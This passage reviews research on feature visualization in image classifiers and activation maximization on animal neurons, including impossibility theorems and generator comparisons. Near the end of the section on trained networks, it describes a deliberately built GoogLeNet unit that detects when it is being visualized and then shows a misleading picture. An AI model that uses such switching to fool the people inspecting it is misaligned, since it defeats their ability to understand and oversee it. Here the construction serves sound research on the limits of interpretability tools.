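Differences in simple features could explain why a visualization and a photograph get low similarity scores in early layers, but not why the scores stay low in later ones. A line drawing of a dog has few of the edges and colours of a photograph, yet both show a dog. Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences in simple features, but they expect similarity in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect parts of objects. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes parts of objects from layer 4a on, only the third of GoogLeNet's nine main blocks, and the low scores continue well past it.

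The correlation may also be low because it treats every unit separately, so the same detector at two places in the image counts as two units. Photographs tend to show one object near the middle, while class visualizations often scatter an object's parts over the frame. A visualization with crocodile jaws in three corners might score low because it activates the right channels in the wrong places. Averaging each channel over all positions before ranking would remove this effect. Without that averaging, the check is good evidence that visualizations do not activate the same units as photographs, but weaker evidence that they do not activate the same detectors.

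Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the scores are low only because the network never saw such images in training. They recomputed r_same and r_diff with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In both sets, photographs of the same class resembled one another far more than the visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. They concluded that either unfamiliarity plays no part or visualizations are much less familiar to the network than NINCO's photographs.

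The second possibility seems likely. NINCO's objects are new to the network, but its images are still photographs, with ordinary lighting, textures and layouts. The result fits the explanation that the search leaves the range of images where the network's training applies. It also shows that the restraints in the 2017 method do not bring the search back into that range.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that it may also help explain why people predict a network's responses better from photographs than from synthetic images. The connection is loose, because the human studies mostly used hidden channels and the check used output units.

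Geirhos and colleagues call their check necessary but not sufficient, comparing it to an X-ray, which can reveal a fracture but cannot show that a patient is healthy. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit detects only the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check because it would activate the layers much as photographs do, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. Photographs that strongly activate a unit can mislead in the same way, and they pass automatically because they are photographs.

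This limits what a good score could show for methods with stronger priors. VITAL is designed to match the activations of real photographs, so a high score would partly reflect its own objective. In the intermediate layers, MACO's images were closer to photographs of their class than images made with Fourier coordinates were, but a distance alone does not show whether an image is as close as another photograph would be. The scale from 0 to 1 does show this. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new visualization method.

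Their own scores come from one method and one network, and they expect that other networks might give different results. In a robust ResNet-50, they found that visualizations and photographs activated units to a more similar degree than in an ordinary one, and that a photograph activated some units slightly more than the visualization did.

### Units that never respond to a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues also counted silent units, which have zero activation for every ImageNet training photograph. A channel is silent if its units are silent at every position.

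| Network | Silent units | Share of all units | Silent channels | Share of all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100,585 | 4.36% | 8 | 0.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 218,994 | 2.28% | 156 | 0.69% |
| ResNet-152 | 669,973 | 3.18% | 433 | 0.60% |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | almost none | 0 | 0% |

Silence looks more widespread when measured by the share of units than by the share of channels, because a channel in an early layer contains thousands of units. Each channel in ResNet-18's first layer has 112 × 112 = 12,544 units. If all eight silent channels are in that layer, they account for 100,352 of the network's 100,585 silent units. Silent units cannot explain the low similarity scores, since GoogLeNet has only 11 of them.

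Geirhos and colleagues visualized five silent and five ordinary channels from one randomly chosen layer of ResNet-50 and found no obvious difference between the two groups. The silent channels had patterns as rich as the others, although they contribute nothing when the network classifies a training photograph.

Such a picture can correctly show an image that would activate the channel, and some photograph outside ImageNet might activate it too. But the picture alone doesn't show that the network uses the pattern. Checking the channel's highest activation on real photographs would reveal whether the channel is silent, which is a good reason to look at photographs alongside any visualization.

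Even when a unit responds, its role in the network depends on its outgoing connections as well as its activation, and activation maximization ignores those connections. Geirhos and colleagues cite a neuroscience example in which Lehky and Sejnowski studied units that looked like edge detectors. The outgoing connections showed that these units detected whether a shaded surface was convex or concave.

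A clear picture of what a neuron responds to also doesn't show how important the neuron is. When DeepMind (2018) deleted neurons from trained networks, a neuron's selectivity had little relationship to how much its removal mattered. Neurons that responded to cats were no more important than neurons with confusing preferences.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a language-model neuron that adds the word "John" to the output both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, and an automatic description of the inputs that activate the neuron does not mention "John".

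Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can alter its visualizations while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same.

### Cats, foxes and cars

Even when a hidden unit responds strongly to photographs, the images optimized to activate it may seem to show several unrelated things. The best-known example is unit 55 in GoogLeNet's layer 4e, the seventh of nine blocks. Its images in *Feature Visualization* showed cats, foxes and cars. The paper's appendix describes similar cases from layer 4d on, although many units in 4e still combined things that look alike, such as satellite dishes and sombreros. It calls the images from the last block, 5b, "mostly nonsensical collages".

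*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the unit famous as a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation became superposition, in which features share units. On this view, the pictures are accurate but the unit is the wrong thing to visualize. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) offers some support for this view. Sparse autoencoders trained on GoogLeNet's early layers split some mixed neurons into more specific features and revealed curve detectors that were missing among the individual neurons.

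In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the 2020 interpretation. The essay proposes, as a working hypothesis, that architectural problems kept GoogLeNet's late layers from learning well and that weak tools made them look more incoherent than they were.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the new reading of unit 55. Cammarata's team tuned the regularizers so that the search followed the activations that real images produce, and looked at what lowers the unit's value most. They concluded that the unit detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, the fronts of cars, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat all raise its value, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. Cammarata attributes the older pictures to shortcuts the search took to a high activation. ImageNet has so many cats and dogs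 that whiskers and fur appeared in the pictures, and researchers mistook them for what the unit detects.

The flames and the fireboat are the best evidence for this reading, because a unit for cats and cars should not respond to them. The explanation of the whiskers is less convincing. The 2017 method had no learned prior that could add whiskers, so they must have come from the network's own gradient, and adding them must have raised the activation or accompanied something that did. The unit may well respond to V shapes in general and to cat faces in particular. Comparing its responses to a cat's face and to a plain V with the same outline and contrast would show how much the rest of the face contributes.

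The round shapes are also weak evidence. GoogLeNet replaces negative values with zero, so later layers receive the same zero whether a ball lowers the unit's value far below zero or only slightly below it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports that the images that most excite a unit often have no visible relationship to those that most inhibit it, particularly in later layers. An opposition between V shapes and circles would then be an exception, and we cannot tell from one unit how often to expect it.

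Whichever reading is right, the network was the same in 2017 and 2026. The constraints on the search had changed, and so had the pictures and the conclusion researchers drew from them.

### The retrained networks

Cammarata bases the broader claim on newly trained networks. In the original GoogLeNet, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller networks, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

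If superposition had caused the mess, a network with less room should pack unrelated things together. 高 describes a more extreme test that cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two detected circles.

This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of neurons always produces arbitrary mixtures. But superposition works best for features that rarely appear together, and curves and circles appear in most photographs. An early layer may therefore be a poor place to look for superposition, and a late layer with many features for rare objects would be a harder test.

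Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows from one subject to related ones during training. In 高's example, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers spreads to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only flowers and broccoli would call the neuron incoherent. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, the late layers were still messy, but the least legible neurons had spread in this way. Almost any two things can be linked by a long enough chain, so the account needs evidence from the stages of training, not just a plausible story about the result.

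The improved networks can show that the mess is avoidable and that GoogLeNet's number of neurons did not make it inevitable. But like the robust classifiers, they are different networks from the original GoogLeNet, so they cannot show what a particular neuron in it detects.

The results for the improved networks are also hard to reconcile with the 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel. In that study, people predicted the responses of units in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, no better than those in GoogLeNet, whether they saw photographs or synthetic images. Yet according to 高, Cammarata's team could interpret more than 99% of the last layer in designs that included ConvNeXt.

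The two results may be compatible. The 2023 study drew units from many layers and used the 2017 recipe, while Cammarata's figure concerns the last layer and newer tools. The standards also differ, because an expert who has studied a neuron can find it easy to interpret even when a stranger cannot predict its response to a new photograph. Cammarata warns against treating any single score of this kind as precise. Asking people to choose between two photographs for the last-layer neurons of both the original and the improved network would test the claim in the same way as the others.

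*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies language models, so it does not test the claims about GoogLeNet.

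## What a maximum can tell about a function

Activation maximization produces an image at which a unit's activation peaks. Researchers use such images to understand how the unit responds to images in general, although knowing where a function peaks normally reveals little about its values elsewhere. In the same study that compared activations layer by layer, Geirhos and colleagues worked out how much one can infer from the peak.

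### Pictures as minima and maxima

We can treat a unit as a function f whose input is an image, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and whose output is an activation rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feature visualization consists of an input x_min where f is lowest, an input x_max where f is highest, and the two values f_min and f_max. This definition favors the method, because a real search may stop at a lower local maximum.

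A decoder is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction of f for every other image. It can stand for a person, a formula or another network, and the theorems don't limit how complex it can be. The decoder might try to predict f(x) exactly, predict it within some margin, or only tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Units that respond differently to most inputs can have the same visualization. For an image of a single pixel with brightness x, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the units x and x^20 both have a minimum of 0 at black and a maximum of 1 at white. At a brightness of 0.8, however, their activations are 0.8 and about 0.012, and x^20 stays below 0.5 until the brightness passes 0.966. Someone who sees only the black and white pixels cannot tell which unit produced them, or whether a brightness of 0.8 would activate it strongly.

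Now suppose we know that the function is affine, which means a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. With one input, only one straight line passes through both points:

f(x) = f_min + (f_max − f_min) · (x − x_min)/(x_max − x_min)

This gives 0.8 for the pixel of brightness 0.8 and rules out x^20. The two endpoints determine the function only because we already knew its form.

### What no decoder can guarantee

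A decoder can always guess the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, for every image (Proposition 1). Its error never exceeds half the range, because all values of f lie between f_min and f_max. But the guess is the same for every image, so it does not help tell strong inputs from weak ones.

By Theorem 1, no decoder can guarantee a largest error below half the range when f may be any function, any neural network, any piecewise affine function (one made of straight pieces) or any monotonic function (one that never switches between rising and falling). For every decoder and every f in one of these classes, the class contains another function f′ with the same visualization, and the decoder's largest error on f′ is at least that large.

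The proof needs only two ramps. With the minimum at 0 and the maximum at 1, they are

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

The function f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs, while f₂ climbs at once and reaches 1 at x = 0.5. The decoder receives the same information about both functions, so it must predict the same value for both at x = 0.5. If it predicts 0.3, it is wrong by 0.3 for f₁ and by 0.7 for f₂. Only the midpoint guess, 0.5, keeps both errors from exceeding 0.5.

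Theorem 2 concerns the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same ramps show that no decoder can guarantee the right answer, because at x = 0.5 one ramp is at its minimum and the other at its maximum.

Both ramps are monotonic and piecewise affine, and a large enough neural network can compute any piecewise affine function exactly, so the argument also applies to networks. Knowing that a network fits its training data as well as possible doesn't help either, because one can construct data that either ramp would fit best. The table lists the results for ten classes of function.

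| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), exactly or within a margin? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some data as well as possible | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No |
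| It is monotonic | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "No" means that each decoder has a large error on at least one input of some function, though it may predict other functions well. For example, a decoder that always draws a straight line predicts x perfectly but fails on x^20.

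The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points. If a convex function has its minimum f(0) = 0 and its maximum f(1) = 1, then f(x) cannot exceed x, so every input below 0.5 must give a value closer to the minimum. Inputs above 0.5 remain uncertain, because x and x^20 are both convex and have this same minimum and maximum. Since the guarantee has to hold for every input, this uncertainty is enough to rule it out.

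### Limits on the rate of change

The rate L, called a Lipschitz constant, limits how much the activation can change when no pixel changes by more than a given amount. For a single pixel with the minimum at 0 and the maximum at 1, only the straight line is possible at L = 1. At L = 2 both ramps are possible, and the user can only guess. At L = 1.2 the activation must lie between 1.2x − 0.2 and 1.2x, so the user can predict it to within 0.1 and is unsure which extreme it is closer to only when x is between about 0.42 and 0.58. The prediction is this good because the extremes lie at opposite ends of the range. If both were near the middle, the user would be less certain of the activation outside them.

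A low L also makes a network harder to fool with small changes, so robust classifiers should be better candidates for a guarantee. But if some pixel goes from black to white between the two extreme images, L must be below 2 for the guarantee to be useful. Changing every pixel of any image by up to 4/255 could then move the unit by at most about 3% of its full range. Adversarial training only teaches a network to keep the right label on slightly altered photographs, and robust ImageNet classifiers still often fail at that, so their L is probably far above 2.

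### When a penalty adds information

An affine function of two pixels shows why even this simple class gets a "No". Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1 + 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.9 + 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂

The linear functions 0.9x + 0.1(1 − y) and 0.1x + 0.9(1 − y), where pixels x and y range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), both reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) they give 0.9 and 0.1. The input that maximizes a linear function has a white pixel wherever the weight is positive and a black pixel wherever it is negative. It therefore shows the sign of every weight but not its size.

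Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularization could remove this ambiguity. For instance, subtracting the penalty λ · Σ(x_i − ½)² pulls every pixel towards mid-grey. The best image then shows the weights, as it did for the first-layer unit under the penalty λ‖x‖², with x_i = ½ + w_i/(2λ), where w_i is the weight of pixel i. With λ = 1, this gives (0.95, 0.45) for f and (0.55, 0.05) for g. The images now differ, and a user who knows λ and the activation at that point can recover the whole function.

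So a regularizer can do more than make an image readable. But the user again needs to know that the function is affine. For a deep network, the same calculation gives

∂a/∂x_i = 2λ(x_i − ½)

at the best image, provided no pixel is at its limit. The picture then shows the gradient at that one image, and the gradient may be quite different at the next.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study explanations of individual decisions, mainly for tables of data. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of possible functions than the decision alone does, where complexity is how well the functions in the set can fit random labels. They prove that a single gradient is informative about linear functions, but not about differentiable functions in general, or even about linear functions with tiny wiggles.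 A wiggle can set the gradient at one point and leave the function nearly unchanged everywhere else. Gradients are also informative if the function cannot be steep or sharply curved, or if the explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood of the input.

### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorems describe the worst case, and a trained network is not an arbitrary function. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which ordinary training could easily learn. They leave open how often training produces such functions, because answering that would require knowing which functions it tends to learn from realistic data.

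Researchers have built a pair of units of the kind the proof describes. They added a unit to GoogLeNet that copies the "feather" unit when the input is a photograph and the "donut" unit when the input is a feature visualization in progress. A small classifier, which tells the two kinds of input apart with 99.49% accuracy, switches between the two behaviors. Feature visualization produces the same picture for the new unit as for the donut unit, but the new unit responds to photographs of feathers. Replacing the whole last layer with such units lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. So two units in a network of ordinary size can share a picture and respond differently to photographs, although here it took deliberate construction.

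The human studies tested networks that nobody had tampered with. With synthetic images as references, people did better than chance at choosing between two photographs. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because a person's way of reading pictures can suit a particular unit. For any such unit, there is another function with the same picture on which that person would do badly. The experiments suggest that trained networks contain more units that suit people than units that don't, at least when the two photographs come from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme photographs, accuracy with synthetic images fell close to chance, as one would expect if the picture shows the peak and little of the slope below it.

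The inputs that activate a channel most may account for little of its effect on the network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) silenced the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's validation photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31.42%, and the top half for 77.46%. Those 15 photographs were more influential than average, since they make up only 0.03% of the set, but nearly all of the channel's effect came from others. One channel in the last block responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so even a perfect image of its peak would probably not show the animals.

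An alternative is to describe a channel as a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. One such description begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. This approach assumes that the channel is roughly affine in a few concepts, which is the kind of knowledge about f that the theorems require.

Other evidence also supports looking at the peak. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied directions inside transformers that represent labelled concepts such as "animal". They measured each direction's activation on tokens, which are pieces of an image or a text. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of a concept's tokens stood out clearly from tokens in examples without the concept. But most images containing the concept had at least one token that did.

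One method that used only the tokens with the most extreme activations detected concepts in a set of everyday photographs with an F1 score, which balances missed and false detections, of 0.83 out of 1. The best of the other methods compared scored 0.69. Including tokens beyond the top 5% to 10% made detection worse. This suggests that the strongest activations may be the best guide to what a direction represents, even if they are a poor guide to everything a unit does. However, these activations came from real images and texts, and the concepts came from human labels.

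If simple functions are easier to infer from their peaks, people should find more nearly linear units easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units with human interpretability scores. They started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps tended to have better scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker over the full 512 steps, and the distance of the search path from a straight line had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). They call this evidence preliminary.

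### Asking for less, or looking at more

We can understand a unit without predicting its response to every possible image. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a guarantee that if a concept closely matches a neuron's responses across a large enough set of test inputs, it will also closely match the neuron's responses on average over the inputs from which that set was drawn. This guarantee relies on responses to the whole set, whereas a visualization shows only the extremes.

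One can also run the network on the inputs in question. In the one-pixel example, computing the activation at 0.8 takes one pass through the network, so nobody has to infer it from the endpoints. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that several popular methods for dividing a network's output among its input features can do no better than random guessing about how the network behaves. They recommend choosing a concrete question and then evaluating the network repeatedly, which can work better than the more elaborate methods. A picture is still useful for suggesting which inputs to try. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend feature visualization for exploring a network and advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis.

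In practice, people usually look at several images generated for a unit. These still don't determine the unit's function, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and behave very differently near them. Photographs that strongly activate the unit have the same limitation.

### Maxima among natural-looking images

Restricting the search to natural-looking images removes one source of error. Suppose photographs contain only pixels with a brightness between 0 and 0.6, and a unit's response has peaks of 0.5 at brightness 0.2 and 1 at brightness 0.9. An unrestricted search returns 0.9, which never occurs in photographs, while a restricted search returns 0.2, the brightness in photographs that the unit responds to most. A strict enough restriction would also defeat the donut circuit, whose switch works only while the input is recognisably synthetic.

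Starting the search from a photograph is not enough. Geirhos and colleagues also tampered with a network so that the search produced nearly the same picture for every unit in a layer, even when it began from a photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) keeps the image close to its starting photograph throughout the search, and reports that the results activate the network much as photographs of the target class do. Without that constraint, the images drift towards ordinary feature visualizations.

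The other source of error remains, because many functions within the range from 0 to 0.6 share their highest and lowest points but differ in between. The theorems therefore apply to natural-looking images as well as to all images. Telling these functions apart requires knowing much more than the peak. The whole distribution q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(λa(x)), for example, would determine the unit's response to every natural image up to a constant, but people see only a few samples from it.

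Most priors also favor some images over others by degree, so a prior's strength can determine which peak the optimization finds, as it did for the stripes and the edge in the row of four pixels.

### Offert's argument

Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, had made a more general version of this point. People understand a network intuitively only once they can see something, and Offert argues that making it visible already involves two acts of interpretation. The first is reducing a space of very many dimensions to a visible form. The second is regularization, which uses a natural-image prior to express the unit in terms of natural images, whether or not its response corresponds to a human concept.

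Offert's main example is a classifier that Yahoo built to recognise images unsuitable for the workplace. Gabriel Goh applied the generator method of Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues to it and produced images ranging from the most to the least pornographic. The least pornographic showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. "Not pornographic" covers almost everything, so it has no typical picture, but the method still produced one. Goh thought the scenery probably came from the counterexamples used in training. Offert concludes that a very specific idea of "safe" had entered the model.

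The generator may also have contributed, because the search had to return some kind of scene even if a blank image would have scored lower. Comparing the classifier's scores for a blank image, ordinary photographs of offices and streets, and Goh's landscapes would show how unusual the landscapes' scores are.

Offert's argument and the theorems concern different assumptions. Predicting a unit's other responses from its peak requires knowing something about the function, for example that it is affine or changes slowly. A natural-image prior is an assumption about images. Whoever chooses the prior chooses a kind of input, and the picture shows which input of that kind activates the unit most. This can still be a fact about the network, just as it is a fact about a neuron that one of 50 photographs activates it most. The picture becomes misleading when a viewer thinks it shows what activates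 the unit most among all inputs.

Offert suggests showing many images instead of one, but concedes that there is no general solution. Images made with the same prior share its restrictions, so it would be more informative to vary the prior too and see which parts of the image persist.

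## Activation maximization on neurons in the brain

Researchers who maximize an artificial unit can compute its activation for the final image directly from the network. They don't have the function that a neuron in a living animal computes. They can fit a model to the neuron's recorded responses and search for an image that maximizes the model's output, but they then have to show that image to the animal. Even if the image looks convincing, the model was wrong if the neuron fires no faster than it does for ordinary photographs.

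Researchers can set up such an experiment in two ways. In one, they show the animal several hundred photographs, pass the same photographs through a trained network, and fit a weighted sum of the activations in one layer to the neuron's firing rate. This weighted sum, called an encoding model, has a gradient, so activation maximization works on it as it does on any other unit. The researchers then show the animal the resulting images, often the next day.

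The other design needs no model of the neuron. A generator draws a batch of images, the animal looks at them, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the firing rates to choose the codes for the next batch. The algorithm needs only one number per image, such as a spike count, so *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) could test the same procedure on units in artificial networks. In practice the search needs a strong prior, because the animal can view only a few thousand images in a session. The searches that fooled ImageNet classifiers with unstructured pixels used up to 50,000 trials per class.

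### The first experiments

Three groups published such experiments in 2019. Two of them studied macaques. Macaque brains, like ours, process the shapes of objects in a chain of areas called the ventral stream, which runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through the intermediate area V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT).

In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an encoding model of V4 to synthesize images that would strongly activate recording sites. These images typically drove a site about 39% above its highest firing rate for natural images. They also tried to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, with only partial success.

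In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker and colleagues fitted a network to the responses of thousands of neurons in mouse V1. Many of the images optimized to excite these neurons had more complicated patterns than the striped patches that textbooks say V1 neurons detect. When the mice saw the optimized images, the neurons responded significantly more than to control images.

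In *Evolving images for visual neurons using a deep generative network*, Ponce and colleagues used the second design in macaque IT. The evolved images excited the neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, and others showed nothing easy to name.

The size of such a gain depends on how many photographs the researchers compare with, since the best of a million will usually activate a neuron more than the best of a few hundred. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses a much larger set, comparing optimized images for neurons in macaque V4 with the most and least activating of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. It reports that the images at each extreme share coherent features, so a low firing rate is also informative for these neurons.

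A single optimal image also may not show which variations a neuron tolerates. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* models the area a mouse V1 neuron responds to as two parts, one that requires a fixed pattern and one where different examples of a texture work equally well. The optimal image contains only one example of the texture, so it doesn't show that others would work too.

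### Two generators on the same neuron

The 2019 evolution experiments used only one generator, so the shapes and textures in the images could reflect the neuron's preferences or the generator's biases. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared two generators by using both at once to search for the same neuron's preferred image.

DeePSim, the generator that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used on artificial units in 2016, tends to produce textures without whole objects. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* attributes DeePSim's flexibility to its training on codes that a classifier computed from photographs. Other codes can produce arbitrary patterns that resemble no object.

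The other was BigGAN, which generates realistic objects from 128 numbers for the class and 128 for variations within it. Its images had an FID of about 10 relative to ImageNet photographs, compared with 197 for DeePSim and 416 for white noise. But BigGAN was much worse at reconstructing random photographs, because it tended to generate an object whatever the target was.

Two macaques had electrodes in V1, V4 and posterior IT (PIT). In each session, Wang and Ponce chose one responsive site, which usually picked up several neighbouring neurons, and ran both searches on it. They mixed the two sets of images so that changes in the monkey's attention would affect both equally. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and its score was the average firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared. The searches ran for 10 to 60 rounds.

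They kept 154 sessions. The table shows how many searches significantly raised the site's firing rate.

| Area | Sessions | Successes with DeePSim | Successes with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

In V1 and V4, the optimized DeePSim images also drove higher firing rates than the optimized BigGAN images. In the V4 sessions where both searches succeeded, Wang and Ponce found that DeePSim reached 0.90 of the session's highest average rate and BigGAN reached 0.78. In PIT, both reached 0.82.

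BigGAN's first images excited neurons in all three areas more than DeePSim's did. In V1 and V4, DeePSim overtook BigGAN within a few rounds. In PIT, BigGAN stayed ahead on average throughout, although DeePSim ended at a similar level. When both searches succeeded in PIT, BigGAN took about 18 rounds to achieve 80% of its gain, and DeePSim took about 22.

In PIT, the total responses to DeePSim and BigGAN images were equal, but their timing differed. DeePSim images produced the stronger response from about 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN images did from 110 milliseconds onward. Two images can therefore produce the same average firing rate even though the neuron responds to them at different times.

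The pictures looked very different. For one PIT site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface and the BigGAN search with a bird-like creature on grass, but the firing rates did not differ significantly. Wang and Ponce think the common element is a curved edge, which also appears in the bird's neck. For another site, both images had an orange-red patch in the same place, inside a dark round object in one and among a jumble of colours in the other.

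Wang and Ponce tested this impression across all sessions. The similarity between the best DeePSim and BigGAN images averaged 0.414 for the same site and 0.397 for different sites. The difference is statistically significant but only about a fifth of a standard deviation. Maps of which image regions predicted the firing had a median correlation of 0.13 for the same site and 0.004 for different sites. They conclude that PIT neurons respond to local features that occur in many objects, rather than to several unrelated things. The examples fit this conclusion well, but the averages support it only weakly, and most pairs of images would be hard to recognize as coming from one site.

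### How much the generator decided

The choice of prior can therefore change what a researcher concludes about a neuron. A researcher using only BigGAN might have described the first PIT site as a bird detector and decided that V1 neurons could not be made to respond more strongly than they did to the first images. With DeePSim alone, they would have seen mostly textures.

Wang says in the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026) that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be misleading, since people chose the test images. A generator trained on labelled objects can mislead in the same way, because it has to produce an object. The curved edge is better supported than the bird or the brown surface, because it appeared under both priors.

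BigGAN may be harder to steer than DeePSim, but Wang and Ponce reply that DeePSim would then have won in every area, and it did not win in PIT. This rules out a handicap that is the same in every area, but the handicap may vary by area. A V1 neuron responds to only a small part of the picture, and BigGAN probably can't change one small part without changing the object. The generators also differ in design, size and training, and Wang and Ponce did not isolate which difference matters. The comparison covers two monkeys and 87 electrode locations, some tested several times.

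They also measured how the firing rate changes around the peak, which the image alone does not show. Starting from the final BigGAN code z*, they moved along separate directions v in code space and recorded the firing rate r(α) = f(G(z* + αv)), where α is the distance moved. This experiment included two more monkeys. After successful searches, 52% of the directions that affected the firing rate gave a bell-shaped curve, which rises to a peak and falls again, and 12% gave a steady ramp. After unsuccessful searches, 25% gave a bell-shaped curve and 36% gave a ramp. A ramp may therefore mean only that the search stopped on the slope below the peak.

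### Prediction and control

The first design also works only if the encoding model is right about the neuron, and researchers usually judge a model by how well it predicts responses to new photographs. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) shows that this measure can miss large differences. Leading models that predicted neural responses about equally well differed when researchers used them to make images meant to produce specific firing rates. Each series of images targeted 11 rates, some far beyond the neuron's natural range.

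In an earlier stage of the work, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face-responsive parts of macaque IT. They used each site's responses to 800 photographs to build two encoding models, one on an ordinary ResNet-50 and one on a robust ResNet-50. For many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs with nearly identical accuracy. For the five most reliable sites, the researchers altered ten photographs in 11 steps each, following a model's gradient, so that the predicted response went from low to high. They showed the altered photographs to the monkey the next day and correlated the measured responses with the intended ones.

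| Monkey | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The ordinary model tended to alter textures such as hair and fur, while the robust model tended to alter the contours of faces. The researchers also made images on which the two models disagreed, one predicting a high response and the other a low one. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the measured responses.

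Prince and colleagues present the lack of a generator as an advantage, since nothing unrelated to the model is added to the image. The starting photograph still constrains the result, because each image is an altered copy of it. But both models started from the same photographs, so this constraint cannot explain the difference between the models.

In an *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* presentation, Wang (2025) describes an extension to five macaques, three brain areas and ten networks. All networks except AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer consistently produced images that changed firing rates as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites.

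*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) explains how a good predictor can fail at control. As an invented example, suppose a neuron's response equals x₁, a coarse feature whose standard deviation across photographs is 1. A finer feature, x₂, has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no effect on the neuron. A fitted model wrongly gives x₂ a weight of 3, so it predicts x₁ + 3x₂. On photographs the error is tiny, and the prediction's correlation with the true response is 0.9996.

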